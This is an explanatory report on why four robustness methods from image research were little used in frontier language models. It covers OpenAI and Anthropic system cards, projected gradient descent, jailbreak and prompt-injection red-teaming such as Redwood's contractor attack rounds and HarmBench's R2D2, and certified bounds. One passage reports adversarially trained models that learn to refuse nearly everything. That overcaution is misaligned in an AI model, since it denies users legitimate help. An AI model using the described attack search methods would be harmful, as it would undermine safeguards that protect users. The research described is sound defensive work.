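# Why certified robustness, formal verification, Bayesian uncertainty and image-style adversarial training saw little use in frontier language models

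## The four methods and what would count as adoption

Adversarial training, certified robustness, formal verification and Bayesian uncertainty estimation are four families of methods for making neural networks safer to rely on. Academic researchers developed them mainly between 2013 and 2022, mostly on small image classifiers. The first three concern how a network behaves on its worst inputs, especially those chosen by an attacker. Bayesian uncertainty estimation concerns how much to trust a particular output.

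The most capable AI systems today are large language models, which write text, computer code and instructions to other software. A handful of companies train them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and these are usually called frontier developers. They face the problems that the four methods address, since people attack their models and the models give wrong answers with confidence. Yet they mostly describe their safeguards in other terms. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layered safeguards for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra: a model trained to refuse, classifiers that screen for misuse, and detection and disruption of threats after the fact. How much safeguards like these draw on the academic work, and why they don't draw on more of it, depends on the method and on what counts as adoption.

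### From classifiers to language models

A network that recognises road signs, for example, receives one photograph at a time, scores each of a few dozen fixed labels, and returns the label with the highest score. Every test photograph already has a correct label, so errors are unambiguous and easy to count. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes early research on attacks in similar terms: the attacker's goal was clear, the target was a simple model, the limit on what the attacker could change was easy to state, and accuracy on a test set measured the result.

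Five terms from that setting recur throughout the subject.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the network get it wrong. Suppose an attacker makes some pixels in a photograph of a stop sign slightly brighter or darker. A person still sees a stop sign, but the network returns "speed limit 60".

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For the road signs, it might be that the attacker wants any wrong label, has a full copy of the network, and can shift each colour value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

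A limit of that sort defines a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input. If x is the photograph, with its colour values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the ball holds every picture x′ whose values each differ from those of x by at most 8/255, or ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so the ball can hold up to 17³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with 3,780 digits and far too many to test one by one.

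A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the output does not change anywhere within a stated set of inputs. For a network f and the stop sign photograph x, it guarantees that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the ball. It applies only to that photograph and that ball, so it gives no assurance about a sticker on the sign or a tilted camera. If the network misclassified the photograph, the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

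A network is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it assigns 80 per cent confidence to each of 1,000 photo labels, about 800 of them should be correct. Because calibration is averaged over the inputs a network receives, a network can be well calibrated on ordinary inputs and still fail on every adversarial example.

With these terms the promise of each method takes two sentences.

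- In adversarial training, the developer searches the perturbation ball for the input that the network handles worst, trains on it, and repeats the search at every step. The promise is a network that resists attacks like those the search can find, with no proof about any others.
- In certified robustness, the developer builds or wraps a classifier in such a way that it can compute a certificate for a given input. The promise is that no attack within the stated set will change the label, including attacks that nobody has yet thought of.
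- In formal verification, an engineer takes a finished network and a precisely stated property (the specification) and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a stated set. The promise is a proof or a concrete counterexample, provided the computation finishes.
- In Bayesian uncertainty estimation, the developer replaces the single best set of network weights with a probability distribution over possible weights, given the data (the posterior), and averages the predictions. The promise is a confidence figure that drops when the network meets something unlike its training data, so that a person or a safer procedure can take over.

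A language model shares some of its machinery with the road-sign network. It too computes scores over a fixed list, but the list consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model works through it again for every token it writes. Given a prompt x, it picks a first token, adds that token to the text, picks the next, and so on. The probability of a whole answer of T tokens is the product of the single steps:

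p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an answer of 200 tokens is one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Choosing each token is a classification, which one could in principle certify or check for calibration, but hardly anybody cares about a single token. A certificate for the next token would rule out a harmless change from "large" to "big", but would leave open whether the following 199 tokens explain how to make a weapon. There is also no set of correct answers to check against. Rando and colleagues point out that developers now aim for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and that whether an answer is harmful becomes a matter of judgement.

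The same authors say that even for classifiers, resistance to small bounded changes, which they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. Some of the low uptake may reflect methods that fell short even in the setting researchers designed them for.

### Three tests of adoption

"Adoption" can mean anything from a research paper to the load-bearing part of a decision to release a model. Three tests, in rising order of what they demand, keep these apart:

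1. The developer publishes research on the method.
2. The developer uses the method in training or running a model that customers can reach.
3. The developer relies on the method in its safety argument, meaning the reasoning by which it concludes that a model is safe enough to release.

A company that publishes a paper on certificates for small image networks passes only the publication test. To pass the reliance test with a certificate, it would have to claim that no prompt in a specified set can produce a specified kind of output, and give that as a reason for release. The tests are ordered by weight rather than time, since a developer could well use a method in a product for years without publishing on it.

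Developers can also use a method in altered form. Training an image network on the worst input within a perturbation ball differs from training a chatbot on hostile prompts written by another model, but both train a model on failures found by a search. Recording which parts of the method a developer kept and which it dropped is more useful than deciding whether both count as adversarial training, which would settle the question by definition.

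Public documents are uneven evidence for the three tests. A developer's statement that it used a method is good evidence that it did, but silence is weaker evidence that it didn't, because developers withhold some information. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards at release, describes its account of the safeguards as a public summary of an internal report, with some details left out because they could help attackers.

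A developer's silence about a method is stronger evidence of non-use for some of the four methods than for others. Developers have good reason to be vague about adversarial training, because an attacker who learns which attacks a model was trained against also learns where the gaps may be. A proof remains valid even if an attacker reads it. Publishing a certificate would show attackers where the guaranteed region ends, which might be a reason to withhold the details, but a company that had one for a deployed language model could gain a good deal with regulators and customers by saying so. If a developer's safety documents don't mention certificates or formal proofs, the developer therefore probably doesn't rely on them. The inference is weaker for uncertainty estimation, because a developer has little security reason to hide it but might use it internally and see no need to mention it.

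### What the companies published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) has the fullest count of frontier developers' safety papers. The three researchers searched the companies' websites and a preprint server for papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They kept those relevant to developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents, and assigned each paper to the category that fit it best.

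Their corrected version has 80 papers. A figure of 61 also circulates. It comes from the first version, which left out relevant papers because of faults in the authors' code, and it still stands on the web page of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank behind the review (IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*). The corrected counts are these:

| Category | What the work aims at | Papers | Share |
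|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Better use of human judgements in training | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Turning a network's weights into concepts people can understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Better worst-case performance on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measuring and reducing a drive to gain resources or control | 3 | 4% |
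| Honest AI | Models that report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Systems that are safe by construction, for instance with formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge or skills | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Small models built to show bad behaviour for study | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
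| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limiting harm even from a model with bad aims | 0 | 0% |

The categories do not match the four methods, so the counts can only set rough limits. Adversarial training and certificates would fall under robustness, which also includes work on models that learn the wrong pattern from their data and on fail-safe behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Formal proofs would fall under safety by design, which also includes attempts to define agency mathematically and proposals to model AI on the human brain. Even if every paper in both categories dealt with the older methods, which is unlikely, they would account for only 12 of the 80 papers.

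Bayesian uncertainty estimation has no category of its own in the review, which may have missed some of the work on it. The preprint search looked for safety-related terms in titles, which a technical paper on uncertainty could easily lack. The review also left out work that Google Brain, then Google's other AI group, did before it merged with DeepMind in April 2023.

Delaney and colleagues identify three categories with little research where they did not expect companies' incentives to grow much: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They considered what a company stands to gain in reputation, in dealing with regulators and in the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback does well on all three counts, since it makes a chatbot less offensive and far more helpful. Safety by design does badly because it is speculative and hard for a regulator to mandate, and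 it seems unlikely to make present systems more useful as long as adding computing power keeps working. Robustness has better commercial prospects because customers in high-stakes fields want it. Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies do more robustness research than they publish, since attackers can also learn from a paper on defences.

That last point limits what anyone can conclude from the ten robustness papers. The review also stops in July 2024, and the field has moved since. Its count included no papers on controlling untrusted AIs or on multi-agent safety. Two years later, OpenAI monitors much of Astra's outside work with software tools for actions the user did not ask for, and reports tests of how Astra responds to messages from other AI agents. So a lack of papers in 2024 did not mean that a developer would have nothing of the kind in 2026. Ideas with an obvious use in a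 product seem to have moved quickly from almost nothing in print to deployment.

In a newer count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, running to 2025. A language model judged from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. Readers objected that the collection missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and one argued that no public source could settle the matter because companies publish so little of their work on frontier models. Finke does not break the safety work down by method, so the 2024 review remains more informative about individual methods.

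### What a current system card contains

Papers are mostly relevant to the publication test. System cards are a better source on use and reliance, and the one OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is long and specific.

OpenAI reports using what it calls adversarial training against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Prompt injection means instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. In its description of how it guards against catastrophic misuse, the company counts this safety training as one layer of defence alongside monitors, restrictions on access and action against abusive accounts. OpenAI's leadership used the fuller internal version of that description when it judged the safeguards sufficient for launch. Adversarial training in a changed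 form therefore meets the use test at OpenAI and, as one layer of several, the reliance test.

OpenAI reports no results from the other three methods in the card's sections on robustness, alignment and safeguards against misuse, which contain no certificate, no formal verification of the network and no Bayesian estimate of the model's uncertainty. The card does give many 95 per cent confidence intervals, but these measure sampling error in test results, not how likely a particular answer is to be right.

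OpenAI reports measured attack success rates instead of guarantees. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran 1,810 selected prompt-injection attacks against Astra. The estimated success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5 per cent, against 27.0 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but it was measured only on those attacks. A certificate would cover every attack in a stated set, including untried ones.

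OpenAI expects that any model built with deep learning will have some universal jailbreaks, meaning those that work across many forbidden requests without redesign. It aims to make finding one take an attacker considerable time and effort. In the alignment section, it warns that a test without failures does not establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings. Formal verification was meant to close this gap between the cases tested and all cases, whereas OpenAI tries to narrow it with more tests, attackers held back from training, and further layers of protection behind the model.

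The absence of certificates, proofs and Bayesian estimates from Astra's safeguards is evidence about OpenAI only, but Anthropic's argument for release is similar. In the summary that opens its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues from evaluations and from comparison with an earlier model. It had judged Claude Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. This does not rule out a role for any of the four methods elsewhere in Anthropic's work.

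### Did the developers know about the methods?

The people who build language models probably knew this literature, so a separate research tradition is unlikely to explain the low uptake. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy wrote one of the founding papers on adversarial training at Google in 2014. DeepMind's 2019 post on robust and verified AI presented specification testing, robust training and formal verification as parts of one programme. Google Brain also had researchers working on uncertainty in deep networks.

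Some of the expertise is still inside the companies, though not always the same ones. Nicholas Carlini, one of the best-known researchers on attacks against image classifiers, stayed in the field as its object of study shifted to language models. In 2017 he and three researchers who work on formal verification, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and David Dill, wrote a paper on adversarial examples with provably minimal changes. He also co-authored the position paper by Rando and colleagues, where he lists Anthropic as his affiliation. That paper discusses certified defences by name but is mostly about jailbreaks, prompt injection and other attacks on language models.

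The fate of Google's work on verification and uncertainty is harder to trace. Google merged Brain into DeepMind in April 2023, which would have reshuffled teams anyway. In the 2024 review, only two papers from all three companies fall under safety by design, which suggests that formal proof was by then at most a small part of their published safety research. Published work can decline because a programme failed, its members moved to other problems, or the company stopped publishing, and a count of papers does not distinguish these causes.

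The presence of experts at frontier developers shifts the question from whether developers had heard of the methods to what stood in the way of using them. It does not show that any developer ran a certified or Bayesian version of a large language model and rejected it after seeing the results. Rando and colleagues argue that certified defences fit the problem poorly. With no formal definition of a harmful output and no natural bound on the attacker, they see "little hope to build defenses upon principled foundations". The paper states its authors' position, not company policy, but two of its four authors work at a frontier developer.

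## Adversarial training: from pixel changes to hostile prompts

Of the four methods, adversarial training has most clearly influenced current language models, and OpenAI lists it among the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra. The term now covers quite different procedures. The standard version comes from work on image classifiers, where *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set out the objective that later studies adopted.

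### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ so that its average loss is small. The loss L is a number that grows as the network puts more confidence in wrong labels. Mądry and colleagues placed an attacker inside that average:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, such as those within a perturbation ball. The attacker looks for the permitted change with the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the developer looks for weights that keep these worst losses low on average (the outer minimum). If the whole expression came close to zero, permitted changes would almost never fool the network. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers use a search to approximate it.

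Suppose a classifier has three inputs with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and returns "stop sign" whenever the weighted sum is positive. The input (1, 1, 1) scores 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε lowers the score most by subtracting ε from the inputs with positive weights and adding ε to the input with a negative weight. This reduces the score by ε × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 3.5ε.

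- With ε = 0.3, the worst input is (0.7, 1.3, 0.7). The score falls by 1.05 to 0.45, and the label holds.
- With ε = 0.5, the worst input is (0.5, 1.5, 0.5). The score falls by 1.75 to −0.25, and the label flips.

The label changes once ε exceeds 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. Real pictures have far more inputs, so the effects of small weights add up. If each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture has a weight of size 0.01, changing every value by 8/255 can move the score by about 0.96, though a person would hardly notice the change.

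Adversarial training would push this classifier towards weights that limit how far an attacker can move the score. For instance, weights of (1.5, 0, 0) give the same score of 1.5 on this input, but a change of 0.5 now lowers it by only 0.75, so the label does not change. However, the classifier now ignores two of its three inputs, which may have carried useful information.

### Projected gradient descent

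In the linear example one look at the weights reveals the worst input. In a deep network, the direction that does most damage changes from place to place, so the attacker has to feel its way. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation ball around the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which tells for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
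3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the harmful direction.
4. Set any value that has left the ball back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then train the network on the resulting picture with its original, correct label.

As a formula, with Π for the projection, one step is:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

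In the linear example, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, a search that starts from the original input lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.15, then 0.80, then 0.45. A fourth step would leave the ball, so the projection undoes it. For small colour pictures, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. The search runs again for every batch of training pictures because the weights have changed, so training takes several times as much computation.

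The evidence that seven steps come near the worst case is experimental. When Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures, it ended in many different places with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, implies that training on the worst input reduces the outer objective. Its conditions do not quite hold for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

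The experiments also showed that adversarial training needs a strong search and a network with spare capacity. Networks trained on a weaker, one-step search learned to handle that search but, at larger values of ε, had no resistance to the stronger one. Networks that were too small returned the same label for every picture.

### How far it got on images

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as birds, ships and trucks. With ordinary training, the larger network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 95.2 per cent of the test pictures correctly. With adversarial training, it correctly labelled 87.3 per cent of the unaltered pictures and 45.8 per cent after a 20-step search for changes that would mislead it. Adversarial training greatly improved resistance, since the accuracy of ordinary networks collapses under such attacks, but it lowered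 accuracy on unaltered pictures by about eight points.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that such a loss may be unavoidable. They constructed a task with one reliable feature, which matches the correct label 95 per cent of the time, and many weak ones, each only slightly more likely to point towards the label than away from it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their mean then has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it points towards the label more than 99 per cent of the time, and a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on it. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 moves the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. The reliable feature takes the values 1 and −1, so a shift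 of 0.06 does not change its sign.

From this they proved that, in this task, a classifier that errs on a share e of ordinary inputs can be right on at most a share 19e of attacked ones. A classifier with 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary inputs can therefore reach at most 19 per cent under attack, and one with 96 per cent can reach at most 76 per cent. More data would not raise these limits, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is part of the task itself.

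Researchers disagree about whether real pictures resemble this task. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the altered inputs in the constructed task are not proper adversarial examples under the paper's stricter definition. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that in standard image datasets, pictures from different classes that lie very close together are too rare to appear in the test sets, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on these datasets. It concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and that the loss comes from the available training methods.

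Later results fit the objection fairly well. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that correctly labels 93.68 per cent of untouched CIFAR-10 pictures and 73.71 per cent of attacked ones, both higher than the 2017 network's scores. The best ordinary classifiers are close to 100 per cent on untouched pictures, so the trade-off has shrunk but not disappeared.

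Progress under attack has become slow, however. The best result stood at 70.69 per cent in 2023, and a modified network design raised it to 71.07. Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the missing ingredient was scale. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures, in 233 combinations, and fitted a curve to the results. For data of perfect quality it has the form

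L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, and E is what remains however large they become. (The exponent α here has nothing to do with the step size above.) The fit showed that earlier record-holders had used networks that were too large for their data. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third of the size gained about a point, and a larger budget produced the 73.71 per cent.

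On the same curve, accuracy under attack levels off near 90 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors, even for images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude is uncertain, but the estimate would have to be too high by a very large factor for human-level performance to be a practical goal.

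They also investigated the cause of the ceiling. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best network, and on average got about 64 per cent right. If people would also correctly label every attacked picture that the network got right, human accuracy would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. Using these labels and those from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which did the same task, the team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39 per cent of the invalid pictures, most people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the object look like a different animal or vehicle.

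The finding comes from a small sample of three colleagues and concerns one collection of pictures and attacks on one very robust network. If it holds more widely, part of the remaining gap comes from a fault in the test. The perturbation ball was meant to guarantee that the correct label stays the same, but it fails to do so for about 7 per cent of the test pictures. Leaving those pictures out raises the network's score to 79.49 per cent, still well short of the 96.46 per cent estimated for people.

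### What changes when the input is text

An attacker can change a pixel's colour value by 1/255 and still have a valid image, but can't change a token slightly, because the vocabulary contains nothing between "cat" and "dog". The gradient still gives a direction that would raise the loss, but a small step in that direction doesn't land on a real token, and replacing the result with the nearest one may undo the increase. The attacker therefore has to search through combinations of tokens, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

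The search therefore takes more computation. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) note in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that even thorough adversarial training on images takes fewer than ten gradient steps per training step, whereas the text attacks of the time needed thousands of model evaluations to succeed.

A weak search is a worse problem for adversarial training than a slow one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) sets out formally that any attack gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can fail. On images the bound seems to be tight, and standard attacks break nearly every undefended classifier completely. On language models, automated attacks typically succeed less than 100 per cent of the time even against undefended models,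 and human attackers do better. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) reports a direct test in which the best text attacks of the day failed to find adversarial inputs known to exist. A model that withstands such a search may be robust, or the search may have missed the inputs that break it. If a developer trains on what the search returns, the outer minimisation reduces the loss on those inputs rather than the worst-case loss.

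Attacks are also harder to define for a chatbot's training examples than for pictures. An attacked picture of a ship keeps the label "ship", so every training picture can be attacked. Jain and colleagues point out that most of a chatbot's training examples are harmless requests, which the model should help with even if someone has tampered with the wording, so it is unclear what an attack on them would be. Training only on harmful requests, with refusals as the correct answers, soon makes the model refuse everything. Adversarial training for a chatbot therefore has to balance attacks with ordinary examples. It also has to work without a perturbation ball, since an attacker can type anything.

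### People as the search

People can search for attacks where automated search is weak. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tried this in a project described in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022). A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to block every continuation in which a character came to harm. The task was meant as a harmless stand-in for situations in which a single failure would be catastrophic. Attackers could use any wording.

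The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds, retraining after each. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand. In the second, a language model paraphrased examples like these, producing 12,514 more. In the third, contractors added 4,904 with the help of a software tool for finding weak spots. The researchers gave every classifier the same total number of excerpts to keep the comparison fair.

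Attacks became harder. Contractors using the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without the tool, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes, though the last figure is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 31 to 67). Performance on ordinary text stayed the same, with the first and last classifiers each missing two of the 2,447 harmful excerpts in a fresh test set. The low failure rate came mainly from a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. Raters still found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

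Four months later Daniel Ziegler published a more sober assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The project had aimed for a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell, but it "fell well short of that target". One of the researchers had since found a glaring failure in about 40 minutes. The classifier gave a passage with a violent death only a 0.10 per cent chance of describing an injury. Ziegler also regretted that the group's first announcement had been too positive.

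Ziegler's explanations apply to the method in general. The contractors had instructions to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on the worst ones. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting the last set of attacks, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. Image adversarial training searches for new attacks at every training step, so a trick that stops working drops out at once. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks, and that it improved little on other inputs. He did not think the project showed that adversarial training fails on text, since a larger model and more frequent updates might have changed the outcome.

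### Training on attacks without a search

Jain and colleagues left out the search. They trained LLaMA-1, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, to follow instructions. A fifth of the time, they inserted a hostile prompt that people had written for an earlier study, with a refusal as the correct answer. They then tested the model with an automated attack they had not used in training.

| Starting model | Share of hostile prompts in training | Harmful requests answered, no attack | Harmful requests answered, under attack | Quality score |
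|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | none | 95% | 96% | 48.51% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 94% | 96% | 44.97% |
| Alpaca (LLaMA after instruction training) | 20% | 89% | 95% | 47.39% |

The training made hardly any difference under attack. A harsher version, which also pushed the model away from harmful answers, made it repeat "cannot" or a single token in reply to almost anything, even when hostile prompts made up only 5 per cent of the training mixture.

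This result is limited evidence against adversarial training, because Jain and colleagues considered it computationally infeasible to train on the automated attack itself. They trained on older human-written attacks instead, and found that this did not protect against the new automated kind, at least at this scale. Simple defences outside the model did much better in the same study. When another language model rephrased each prompt first, the attack's success rate on one model, Vicuna, fell from 79 to 5 per cent, though the answers became somewhat worse. That gave developers a reason to consider defences outside a model before attempting costly changes to its training.

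### Bringing the search back

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models and defences against them, also introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), a training method much closer to the image version. Producing one attack from scratch took about 20 minutes on a graphics processor, far too long to do at every training step, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and gradually improves them as the model changes. At each of 500 training steps, it draws eight prompts from the pool, refines them with five rounds of automated search against the current model, and trains the model on the results. It replaces a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied.

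The training loss has three parts. For an attack prompt x that aims at a harmful text t, the first two are:

L_away = −log(1 − p(t | x))

L_toward = −log p(refusal | x)

The first loss term grows when the model is likely to write the harmful text, and the second grows when it is unlikely to refuse. The third is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful. The run took 16 hours on eight processors.

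The type of attack used in training succeeded against R2D2 5.9 per cent of the time. Against the chat versions of Llama 2, which had been the most robust open models, it succeeded 31.8 per cent of the time (7 billion weights) and 30.2 per cent (13 billion). R2D2's resistance to every other attack in the benchmark also improved, but less so for attacks that differed most from the one used in training. Averaged over a larger set of attacks, both Llama 2 models, which Meta had hardened by more conventional means, were more robust than R2D2. The comparison is not clean, because the models also differ in other ways, but it does not support the idea that a min-max search on one type of attack protects a model better overall than broad safety training.

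*HarmBench* presents the effect on usefulness as small. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, against 6.5 for a conventionally trained model built on the same base. The two models had different instruction training, so the defence's own effect could be larger or smaller than half a point.

In the same benchmark, larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones from the same family, across six families of models with 7 to 70 billion weights. This suggests that size alone gives a language model little protection. Mądry and colleagues had found that capacity was crucial, but in networks trained against attacks from the start. The R2D2 demonstration used a single model of 7 billion weights, so whether size would help a language model trained that way remains open.

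### Searching between the words

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, before processing it further. If the attacker changes the embeddings instead of the tokens, the input is continuous again, and projected gradient descent works much as it does on images. The search can also change the numbers computed deeper in the network, an approach called latent adversarial training. Both methods replace thousands of trials with a few gradient steps.

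Perturbing embeddings during training predates today's chatbots. Jain and colleagues mention a 2019 method that did this to improve language models' performance, not to defend against attackers. As a defence, it trains the model on attacks that nobody could carry out, because no user can type an input that lies between two words. A small enough ball around a prompt's embedding contains no other prompt, and although a larger one contains some, similarity of embeddings is a poor guide to which prompts an attacker would try. The hope is that a model that resists these artificial changes will also resist real attacks, but only tests with real prompts can show whether it does.

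Rando and colleagues count this "virtual" adversarial training among the ad hoc defences, along with training on known attacks, external classifiers and random changes to the input. They object that none of these produces a system whose security anyone can formally analyse or quantify, and that the first evaluations of some of them were too favourable. This is a fair objection to any claim of guaranteed security, but a weaker one if the developer claims only to have made attacks rarer or harder to carry out.

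### The same method, a descendant, or ordinary safety training?

The published experiments differ in who does the searching, how often the search is repeated, and what the attacker is allowed to change.

| Work | Who or what searches | How often | What the attacker may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | Gradient search | Every training step | Pixels, within a fixed ball |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Contractors and a paraphrasing model | Three rounds | Any wording |
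| Jain and colleagues | Nobody; the prompts already existed | Never | Any wording |
| *HarmBench* (R2D2) | Automated text search | Every training step, on part of a pool | Wording, within one type of attack |

The original method does more than enlarge the training set because it runs in a loop. It searches for the current model's weaknesses, trains the model on what it finds, and then searches again. R2D2 follows this loop closely, and Redwood's project follows a slower version of it. The experiment by Jain and colleagues is also called adversarial training, but it is ordinary safety training on a fixed collection of hostile prompts.

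Frontier developers began with ordinary safety training. *HarmBench* described the defences built into models at the time as little more than fine-tuning and preference training on safety data, citing work from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Rando and colleagues describe one strand of current practice as adversarial training against attacks already known to work, and give a 2022 Anthropic paper and a 2024 OpenAI paper as examples. This practice counts as a descendant of the image method when people or trained attack models attack each new version and the developer trains on the attacks that succeed. If the developer collects attacks once and fine-tunes on them, it is safety training with harder examples. OpenAI uses the term "adversarial training" for Astra, but the term alone does not show which of these it means.

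Both differ from the method used for images. A developer that repeats the loop still alternates between attack and training, but has no fixed set S and no reason to think that the search comes close to the worst case. Without these, the developer can't rely on the argument that made Mądry and colleagues hopeful, that resistance to one strong search implies resistance to nearly all others. The results for R2D2 and the injury classifier suggest otherwise, since both improved most clearly against attacks that resembled the training material. OpenAI's practice of testing Astra with attackers held back from training therefore matters more than it would for an image classifier, because if familiar attacks rarely succeed, the model may only have learned to recognise them.

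Adversarial training on hostile prompts can still make attacks take more time or computation. Jain and colleagues argue that the attacker's computing budget is the natural limit for attacks on language models, and that a defence that greatly raises the computation required is worth having even if it can be beaten. Redwood's project made a modest gain of this kind by doubling the time its contractors needed per attack. Extra time per attack is useful to a developer that also monitors use and bans abusive accounts, because it leaves more opportunity to notice the attempt. It is not enough for a system in which one failure would be a catastrophe, which was the case Redwood had in mind.

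## Certified robustness: guarantees within a small distance

A measured attack success rate depends on who attacked and how hard they tried. Researchers working on certified robustness wanted a figure that no future attack could disprove, and they accepted a narrow scope to get it.

### A floor and a ceiling

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports both kinds of figure for the same classifiers, which labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. An attacker could replace every word with one of up to eight similar words. The median review had 10³¹ permitted versions, too many to test one by one. Sometimes a single swap changed the label. A normally trained classifier rated a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but rated it as positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

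The quantity of interest is robust accuracy, the share of reviews that a classifier labels correctly in every permitted version. A search for harmful swaps gives a ceiling on it, because the search may miss some. A certificate gives a floor, because the calculation behind it may be too cautious. Jia and colleagues computed the floor with interval bound propagation, which passes the range of possible values through the network layer by layer. These are the results for one type of network on 1,000 test reviews:

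| Training | Correct under the search attack (ceiling) | Certified correct (floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly swapped words added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| On the computed bound itself | 75.0% | 74.2% |

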